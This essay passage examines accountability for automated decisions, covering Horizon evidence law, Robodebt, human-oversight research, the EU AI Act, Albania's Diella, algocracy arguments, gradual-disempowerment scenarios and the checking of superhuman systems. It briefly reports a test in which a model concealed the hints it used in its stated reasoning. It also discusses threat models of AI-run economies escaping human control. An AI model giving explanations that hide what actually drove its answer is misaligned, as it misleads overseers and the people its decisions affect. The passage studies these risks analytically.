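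The presumption remained in force after the convictions were overturned. The Ministry of Justice took evidence on it from January to April 2025. In February 2026 the justice minister Baroness Levitt told the Lords that the presumption "can create an enormous obstacle for defendants", but she thought a broad repeal could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because text messages, medical records and printouts from the vehicle licensing agency all count as computer evidence. She saw a much better case for a narrower change covering convictions that rest solely or mainly on a computer's output. Her speech is in Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

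On 10 March Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a compromise under which courts could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). This would have let courts admit most text messages while requiring more proof for a disputed Horizon printout. Arbuthnot said that France, Germany and India all had stricter rules and that their criminal courts still functioned.

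Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with Levitt, who seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts run cases. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, suspected that the government considered the problem "too hard to deal with", according to Parallel Parliament. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next changes to those rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October and did not alter the parts on hearsay and expert evidence.

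New rules could make it easier to challenge software without abolishing the presumption. That might be enough for a program like Horizon, where an expert with the error logs can find the fault. It would do less for evidence from an AI model that its own developers can't fully explain. In the March debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Hamwee recalled that during a 2022 inquiry into technology in the justice system she had often wondered how it would feel to go to prison on evidence that nobody could explain. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes the cover-up of a bug in the court service's own systems that had made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

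### The arithmetic of Robodebt

Robodebt's flaw was visible in its method, even without error logs. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office usually had only an annual figure, so from 2015 the Department of Human Services divided that figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned the result every fortnight. If this was more than the person had reported, the department treated the difference as undeclared income.

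For example, a woman might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, or $2,000 a fortnight, then lose her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. The department divides $26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year.

Suppose the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. (The real rules were slightly more complicated.) Her supposed income of $1,000 would reduce the benefit by 0.6 × $900, or $540, leaving her entitled to $10. Over 13 fortnights, the department would claim that she owed $7,020, though she had been entitled to all of it.

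| | Her real income | Income after averaging | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fortnight in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 | Not claimed |
| Each fortnight out of work | $0 | $1,000 | $550 | $10 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income all year. But people usually claim unemployment benefits because their income is not steady, so the method was least accurate for the people it targeted.

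Staff had used averaging before, but had usually checked with employers too. Under Robodebt, the department sent recipients a letter and left them to prove it wrong, often with payslips that were several years old. If they did not reply, the department used the average. Like the subpostmasters, recipients had to disprove a computer's figure with records that someone else was better placed to obtain.

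### Officials who knew

The government later accepted that it had unlawfully raised about A$1.7 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$750 million of this. A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The commission estimated that running and then dismantling the scheme cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

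Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the proposal sent to the Cabinet the following year did not mention this problem. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. Officials gave the ombudsman's office misleading information when it investigated in 2017.

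People who challenged their debts often won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal these decisions, so no higher court considered the question and the scheme continued for everyone else. The scheme ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

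The government announced refunds in 2020, and a class action settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered more evidence of what officials had known, the claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A separate inquiry found in 2024 that 12 public servants, including two former heads of department, had breached their code of conduct 97 times.

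Better explanations would probably have helped the subpostmasters more than the welfare recipients. If jurors had known how one keypress could show up as an £8,000 loss, many might have doubted the printouts. Robodebt shows that making a system understandable does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. Its flaw was easy to explain, and journalists, welfare lawyers and the department's own staff explained it repeatedly from early 2017. Officials understood enough, but the scheme promised large savings and nobody with the power to stop it wanted to hear that it was unlawful.

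### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Governments often respond to failures like these by promising that a person will check the computer's decisions. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies from around the world. He concluded from earlier experiments that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He argued that the policies can therefore do harm by making a flawed system seem safe and letting the agency blame the system's mistakes on the person checking it.

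Newer experiments mostly support him:

- In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. Those who received correct advice scored about 85 percent. Those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 percent.
- Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates. Without biased advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they followed it up to 90 percent of the time.
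- The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.
- Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant they could consult. In the first of their three experiments, access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong.

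These experiments used written cases, puzzles or simulated decisions. A welfare officer who sees the same kind of file every day might do better, and there is some evidence of this. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made a risk-scoring tool show some wrong scores. The staff were more likely to override the tool when its score was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had information besides the score.

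In an experiment with 2,784 people, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) found that participants accepted more of an AI's mistakes if they had to correct each one they flagged. Rejecting a recommendation similarly takes extra work in many offices, where an official can approve it with one click but has to write a justification for rejecting it.

Even a fairly good reviewer can make an accurate system worse. Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after the review is

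*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

A reviewer who corrects half of a system's errors but wrongly changes 3 percent of its correct decisions would raise an error rate of 2 percent to about 3.9 percent, but would cut an error rate of 30 percent to about 17 percent. Human review is most useful when a system makes a lot of mistakes, and Robodebt removed it from a system that made many.

Green proposed instead that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case. This would have suited Robodebt, because a trial comparing averaged incomes with real payslips would have exposed the problem within weeks. It is less helpful for rare faults like Horizon's, which a trial might never trigger. Brunnermeier objects to making people approve AI trades for similar reasons, though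 his main concern is that they would not understand the trades at all.

### What the European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit and welfare. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

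- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

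The first of these abilities is close to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require for tracing. The second is a weaker safeguard, because a person can know about automation bias and still have it, as the trained doctors in Pakistan showed. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring and welfare from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

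Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably not have applied to Horizon or Robodebt. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Horizon added up transactions, and Robodebt estimated people's fortnightly income by dividing their annual income by 26.

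## Governments that hand public decisions to AI

Horizon and Robodebt ran on simple rules that an expert could have explained to a court. Since 2025 several governments have announced that they will use AI systems, which are much harder to explain, to award contracts or write rules. So far they have handed over much less than the headlines suggest. The more serious worries are about what would happen if governments did what they have announced, and whether governments that no longer needed people would keep serving them.

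### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, presented a new cabinet that included a computer program, Diella. He put it in charge of public procurement, the government's purchasing of goods, services and building work from private companies. The European Union, which Albania hopes to join, has repeatedly criticised corruption in Albanian procurement. Rama said that procurement decisions would gradually pass to Diella and that this would remove opportunities for bribery, according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

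Diella had started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that Albania's National Agency for Information Society built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. A month after the appointment, it was still a smiling avatar that gave users simple answers, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). DW found no evidence that it made any decisions. The government had published nothing about its training data, its code or the people supervising it.

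Diella is not legally a minister. The president's decree appointing the cabinet omitted Diella and gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that, under the constitution, a minister has to be a physical person who answers to citizens. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) points out that ministers must be mentally competent adult citizens, which is why many people consider the appointment symbolic.

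Rama replied by showing parliament a video on 18 September. In it, the avatar said the constitution "doesn’t speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Parliament approved the government's programme with 82 of 140 votes. The opposition Democratic Party said it would challenge the decree in the Constitutional Court (Periskopi, *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*).

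The video's argument is weak because a minister needs a body for practical reasons. A human minister who breaks the law can lose the job or go to prison, and neither threat can deter a chatbot.

The opposition also objected that the decree gave Prime Minister Rama direct responsibility for the system, according to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*. Naming a responsible person is arguably the best thing about the decree. But the tracing condition for meaningful human control also requires that person to understand what the system can do, and Rama's promise that it would make public tenders completely incorruptible casts doubt on whether he does. It is also awkward that he would control the program that assesses his own ministries' contracts.

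### What Diella has done since

In 2025 Rama said AI would power 95 percent of the procurement process by 2026 and that he expected the system to be fully operational by the end of that year, Tirfax News reported. He was more careful about who would decide in a later speech for the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, which the Albanian Government published. He claimed a very high percentage of the work no longer involved people, but said the "competent commission" would still make the final decision, using information from Diella, and that anyone who wished could review the process by hand.

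On 17 November 2026 Rama said that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He described Diella as being prepared for its role. Under the plan, bidders will no longer have to collect certificates, because Diella will assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers. Diella will also oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of budgets and the evaluation of bids. The government is adding a second assistant, called Gjoni, according to *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026).

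The government has given conflicting dates for this. In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected AI to be in use that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives her target as autumn 2027. Fourteen months after the appointment, there was no public evidence that Diella had decided any tender.

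Rama's figures suggest that Albania could make progress without AI. He said in November that the share of procurement procedures negotiated directly, without open competition, had fallen from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent by 2025. If he is right, nearly all of that improvement came from ordinary changes to rules and institutions.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency that built Diella is under investigation over alleged bid rigging. In December 2025 a court put the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. The actress whose face and voice Diella's avatar uses has also sued over the use of her image.

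The investigation points to a problem with the idea of an incorruptible program, because someone has to tell the program what to look for. Suppose company A offers to build a school for €10 million and scores 60 out of 100 for quality, while company B asks for €12 million and scores 90. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price, and B gets 100 × 10/12, or about 83. If price counts for 70 percent of the score, A wins by 88 points to 85. If it counts for 60 percent, B wins by 86 to 84. A program would apply whichever weighting it was given, so an official who wanted B to win would only need to get the weight for price set at 60 percent.

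Diella could still reduce petty corruption, because a clerk can't demand a bribe for a certificate that the system collects automatically. It would also leave a record that investigators could use. But a losing bidder who complains to the country's Public Procurement Commission needs to know why the other company won, and the commission would have little to review if officials couldn't explain the score.

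Procurement is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so DW's description of systems like this as high-risk under the Act is doubtful. The Act doesn't yet bind Albania in any case.

### Rules drafted by AI

In January 2026, the newsroom ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that AI could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. According to ProPublica, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule or even a very good one, and that "good enough" would do. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini producing the text in about 20 minutes. The department had already used Gemini on an aviation rule that was not yet public.

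This use of AI is more consequential than Diella, although Gemini was not given the title of minister, because the department's rules cover areas like aircraft maintenance and gas pipelines. American law provides some protection. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasons don't support it.

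Those safeguards depend on the published reasons being the ones officials weighed. A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any rule, including a bad one, and an official who has 30 days for the whole job may not notice what is missing. Outsiders could still read the text and object to it, but they would find it harder to tell whether anyone in the department had thought about the problem.

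The United Arab Emirates has announced more ambitious plans to use AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to use AI to connect the country's laws with court rulings and data on the laws' effects, and to suggest changes. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent. In June 2025 it announced that an AI system would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. As in Albania, ministers keep the final decision. Emirati citizens can't vote out the government or elect a parliament with the power to block a law, so they already had little control over legislation.

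### Companies without humans

In 2026 Argentina's government announced plans to allow companies run without humans. The plans could matter even if few such companies appear, because a company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and sue people.

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how existing US law might let someone put a program in control of a company. The founder sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the program decides, and then resigns as its only member. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and no well-known business works this way.

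A company without people would make redress harder. Someone it cheated could sue and perhaps seize its assets, but a court punishes serious wrongdoing by fining, disqualifying or jailing directors. A company with no directors and little money would have little to lose. Lawmakers could partly address this by requiring insurance, or a human guarantor who pays when the company can't. But the company would then not be entirely without humans, and the guarantor, like Rama, would have to answer for decisions that someone else's software made.

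### Danaher's argument against rule by algorithm

The legal philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that good results alone, such as better roads and cheaper schools, would not justify plans like these. By algocracy he means a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people can do within it, though officials can still be formally in charge. In his example, software in Amazon warehouses assigns each product to any shelf with room. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software's directions.

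His central argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A procedure for making public decisions is legitimate only if people can participate in it and comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

A procedure is legitimate here if it gives a government the right to impose its decisions on people. Danaher modelled the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund thought that even if experts would decide better, they would have no right to rule on grounds that other people can't understand.

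Suppose a program selects a woman for a tax audit. Danaher thinks the state treats her as an equal only if she can examine and challenge the factors the program used. He doesn't expect everyone to read computer code, but he thinks it isn't enough for her to know that the program is good at finding tax evaders.

He supports the second premise with three observations. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. Machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote. Programs are usually built on top of other programs, so someone who understood every part might still struggle to understand what they do together.

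Governments could respond by refusing to use such systems. Danaher thinks this would often be impractical, and that it might also be wrong. Algorithms can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and a carefully designed one might be less prejudiced than the officials it replaces. So he considers four ways to keep the systems and still let people participate:

- **Human review.** Reviewers can't check a system they don't understand. If only specialists understand it, everyone else has to defer to them, which brings back epistocracy. Experiments since then suggest that reviewers also miss many errors they could in principle catch.
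- **Making people cleverer**, with drugs or implants. Modest improvements would not let anyone follow a calculation with billions of inputs.
- **Letting citizens record officials**, as officials already record them. This would give people more data, but they would still have to make sense of it.
- **Personal AI assistants** that explain the government's algorithms. Companies and governments would keep the best data, and most people would depend on whoever built their assistant. They might also just do what it told them.

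He thought that some combination of review and enhancement was the most promising, but was not optimistic that it would arrive in time.

The first premise seems too strong. Few British voters understand quantitative easing, but it would be odd to conclude that the Bank of England had no right to do it. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts, but he calls this a compromise that they should overcome if they can. A weaker premise, for example that someone who answers to the public must understand the decision, would be easier to defend. It would allow central banks but still rule out a procurement system that nobody could explain.

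The second premise depends on the kind of algorithm. Danaher thought that making a system easier to interpret would probably make it less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has since argued that this is often untrue when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and income. In a 2019 paper she cited a set of three short rules, based on age, sex and criminal record, that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use but whose workings are secret. A welfare or tax agency may therefore not need an opaque system.

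This helps less with language models, which have no simple substitute. They can explain themselves in plain English, which Danaher's examples could not, but the explanation may leave out what actually influenced the answer. In a 2025 test, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about 25 percent of the time. A citizen reading such an explanation could think she understood a decision when she did not.

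### Whether opacity itself is the problem

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, agrees that rule by algorithm seems illegitimate but thinks that Danaher has not shown why. On this view, opacity harms legitimacy only when it leads to a violation of people's rights or of their rulers' duties to them. A minister who refuses to explain why she closed a hospital wrongs the public because she had a duty to explain. An algorithm doesn't seem to have duties in the same sense, so its opacity can't breach them. Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply less forcefully to algorithms, and that critics of rule by algorithm need a new argument.

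Courts have tended to reason as Volkov describes, by asking which right the opacity affected. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people for possible welfare fraud. The government had refused to disclose how the system calculated risk. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI breached the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check whether the intrusion was justified. It did not ban governments from using complicated algorithms altogether.

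In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in more detail on what an explanation must include. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, understandable account of how her data had led to that result, and that sending her a complex formula would not be enough.

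Volkov's conclusion matters most for a government with no humans in charge. In every actual case, people chose to use the system, and they already had duties when they did. The Albanian commission that awards a contract owes the losing bidder reasons whether it used a spreadsheet or Diella. If it can't give them because it relied on a program it doesn't understand, the commission is at fault. Danaher's argument would still hold in a narrower form, as an objection to officials who make themselves unable to fulfil their duties to people.

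### States and economies that no longer need people

Governments' duties are useful only if someone can enforce them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people's power to enforce them depends heavily on people being useful, and that AI could take that power away without machines rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable.

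People influence the economy and the state explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence both implicitly, because neither could run without them. A café caters to its customers' tastes because they have money to spend, and they have money mostly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of the economy, and around 60 percent of national income goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this implicit influence because they have never lived without it.

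A government might come to need people less if AI did most of the work. Suppose it now raises $60 of every $100 in revenue by taxing wages. If a tenth of its workers go on strike or leave the country, it loses $6. If AI reduced wage taxes to $5, the same strike or departure would cost it 50 cents. Everyone would still have a vote, but a government that wanted to ignore voters would have less to fear.

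The change could happen without anyone choosing it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which leaves fewer people able to do those jobs. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the money lobbying against limits on it, so as people lose influence over the economy, they can lose influence over politics too.

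Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people grow richer through welfare payments or shares but control an ever smaller part of an economy whose activity mostly has nothing to do with them. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues write that people might end up like farmed cattle, which depend for food on a system they can't understand or influence.

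The comparison captures the helplessness well, but it may be too optimistic. Farmers feed cattle because they profit from them, but in this argument people would no longer be profitable. Horses may be a closer comparison. The United States had more than 20 million of them around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them.

People can also lose influence over events they still understand. Unlike Harari's horse, the people in *Gradual Disempowerment* might understand what was happening and still be unable to do anything about it, as Robodebt's critics were for years. If so, better explanations of AI may not be enough to keep people in control.

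The nearest thing to evidence comes from oil-rich countries, whose governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over many decades, reported in 2011 that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one.

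This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes. The evidence is inconclusive, though, because even the richest oil state needs human soldiers, police officers and clerks. They can refuse orders, as many soldiers and officials have done in revolutions. A government that could replace them with AI would escape a limit that every past government has faced.

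### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, a 2021 online essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how the economic half of this might happen. In his story, several companies start selling software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that the managers let it run their departments. Eventually it replaces chief executives too, and companies that don't adopt it lose customers.

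The automated companies can deal with one another faster than with companies run by people. Those in mining, construction, electricity and manufacturing begin to supply each other with everything they need, and form what Critch calls a production web. By then the businesses are too fast and complicated for their human directors to follow. Some directors are worried, but profits are excellent and each company is obeying the law as far as anyone can tell. When people finally agree that the web is using up things they need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to switch it off.

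Critch argues that competition between companies could produce the result in this story even if each program did what its buyer asked and none sought power or deceived anyone. Regulators who inspected the programs one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, much as researchers found with the high-frequency traders in the flash crash.

The story is not a forecast, and some of its steps are doubtful. Governments have broken up monopolies and nationalised whole industries when they had a strong enough reason. For the story to come true, owners of farmland and water would also have to keep selling, and regulators would have to keep giving permission, long after the harm had become visible.

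### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a more basic objection in an online discussion of Critch's essay. If AI systems served their users, those users could ask where the economy was heading and what to do about it. Owners also want to avoid running out of drinking water, so a competent and loyal AI adviser would warn them. Advisers working for different countries or companies could help them negotiate a way out. On this view, the disaster happens only if the systems are not loyal, which is a familiar problem that researchers are already working on.

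AI advisers might leave the public better informed than ever, which is a strong reply to the idea that people would drift into disaster without noticing. They could read a thousand-page budget for a voter and tell her what it would cost her, and perhaps make Dewey's hopes for public discussion more realistic. But knowing about a problem doesn't make competitors cooperate. Each company in Critch's story could receive an accurate warning and still automate, because it would go bankrupt if it alone held back. Advisers would also need to be loyal to the public, but most people will probably use ones that a few large companies built.

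Others object that people would keep their legal power. Shareholders own the automated companies and can replace their management, and voters can tax the companies or close them down. A program cannot own property or vote unless a legislature allows it, which is one reason to be wary of companies without humans.

It is harder to say how useful this legal power would be. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means showed that shareholders of large American corporations had already lost most practical control to managers, who knew the business better. The shareholders still did well, partly because managers had to publish audited accounts and worried about lawsuits. The AI researcher Beren Millidge described a less comforting precedent in a 2025 essay. Europe's aristocrats owned much of the land when industrialisation began, but still lost their dominance to people who were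 better at running the new economy.

The aristocrats lost power slowly, though, and most of their descendants live comfortably. Whether people would fare as well depends mainly on whether they use their legal power while governments and companies still need them. A legislature could require a named person to answer for every automated public decision, or bar companies from operating without directors. Either rule would take little effort to adopt now, but would be much harder to impose on an economy that already ran without people.

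## Chess, Go and mathematics: learning from and checking a stronger system

A named person can answer for an automated decision only if they can understand it, or at least check it. Board games and mathematics offer some of the best evidence on whether people can do either when a program outperforms them. Go and chess players have spent years studying programs that beat them, and mathematicians can now use a computer to check a proof that none of them understands.

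### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Professional Go players hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved quickly once programs could beat them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of each professional game in their sample, which ran up to 2021.

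To judge the moves they used KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. KataGo picked its own best move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the player's. The score for a move was

100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move).

If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 percent, the player scores 97.

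After superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017, the score for most moves rose by about 0.6 points. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains could add up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who had not improved, though chances of winning can't simply be added together.

Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that led to a sequence not found in the records. Before AlphaGo, these new moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, they improved by about 1.1 points and nearly caught up with the other moves. Players also began to leave the familiar sequences earlier.

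Several tests suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' favourite moves. The players improved even in the roughly 60 percent of their moves that differed from KataGo's choice. They also improved in moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 percent of games had entered a sequence that no earlier game had followed. And they replied better to moves that KataGo would not have chosen, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

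The players had therefore learned something that still worked in positions they had never seen, which is close to what Brunnermeier means by understanding. But they did not catch up with the programs. Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat.

He was slightly too pessimistic. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to look for positions that KataGo misjudged. It found that KataGo failed to recognise the threat when an opponent slowly encircled a group of stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games with it in 2023. This supports Rajan's point that people can use one AI to find the weaknesses of another, although anyone can confirm a weakness in Go by winning the game.

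### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

Go players mostly had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Before it moves, the program also searches through possible continuations, keeping some and rejecting others. The researchers compared the lists from a good continuation, *z*⁺, with those from a worse one, *z*⁻. They then looked for a set of weights *v* such that

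*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, with as few weights as possible above or below zero. Such a set of weights picks out something that the good plan has and the bad plan lacks. Schut and colleagues call this a concept, though it has no name.

The researchers kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if it could be taught. To test whether it could be taught, they trained another program on examples of the concept and checked whether that program then chose better moves.

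Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. In one position, most strong players would capture on the right-hand side of the board with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to the back row to regroup its pieces on the left. After studying AlphaZero's moves and calculations in examples like this one, all four grandmasters found its moves more often than before.

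Four people are too few to show how large the effect is, and some of the gain may have come from learning that the answer to these puzzles was usually a strange move. But their comments suggested they followed AlphaZero's plans and were not just guessing.

The result is encouraging for anyone worried by Harari's horses, because it suggests that people can learn some of the concepts that a machine uses and they don't yet understand. It cannot show how many, because the researchers discarded any concept that another program could not learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones that were hardest to teach. The experiment also relied on some of the best chess players alive, who could generalise from examples without the explanation in words that a minister or juror would need.

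### Why markets are harder to learn from than games

A good reply to an opening in Go stays good after everyone has learned it, whereas a profitable trading strategy often stops working once other traders copy it. The rules of Go are also fixed, but governments change the rules of finance, sometimes because of what traders have just done.

A Go player finds out within hours who won, while a central bank has to wait a year or two to see the full effect of an interest-rate decision. By then, a war or a pandemic may have changed inflation too. The Go program KataGo could also play out thousands of continuations from any position, but nobody can go back to 2021 and try a different interest rate.

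Go players also agree on what winning means, so Shin and colleagues could use KataGo as a judge without understanding it. Its victories show that its judgment is good. A program that recommended a faster return to low inflation could not be checked this way, because people disagree about how many job losses a faster return would justify.

Learning from a stronger system also depends on having access to it. Anyone can download KataGo and use it to analyze a move, while a hedge fund has a strong reason to keep its trading program secret. Parts of finance give quick feedback, such as the price a program gets when it sells a large block of shares, and people could probably learn a good deal there. They would learn least about crises, which are rare and differ from one another.

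### A proof that took 88 hours

If people can't learn from a system, they may still be able to check its answers. Mathematics is the best example. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes of $1 million each.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In their usual form, the main equation is

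∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*Δ*u* − ∇*p* + *f*.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *ν* its viscosity (how thick it is), *p* the pressure divided by density, and *f* an outside force on the fluid. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the agents proved that a fluid at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. Proving any one of four statements would settle the official problem, and this result proved two of them.

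The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and check it. Referees often need months to check a long proof. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, so they did not have to wait for someone to read every page.

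### What a proof checker guarantees

An ordinary mathematical proof leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, while a formal proof includes them all. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could do this checking by hand in theory, but there are so many steps that they use a computer.

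Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks each step of a proof and rejects any step that does not follow, so the AI that wrote the proof does not need to be honest or even competent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that people can export a proof and check it with separate software. A false proof would then get through only if both checkers had a similar mistake. This precaution is worth taking because Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

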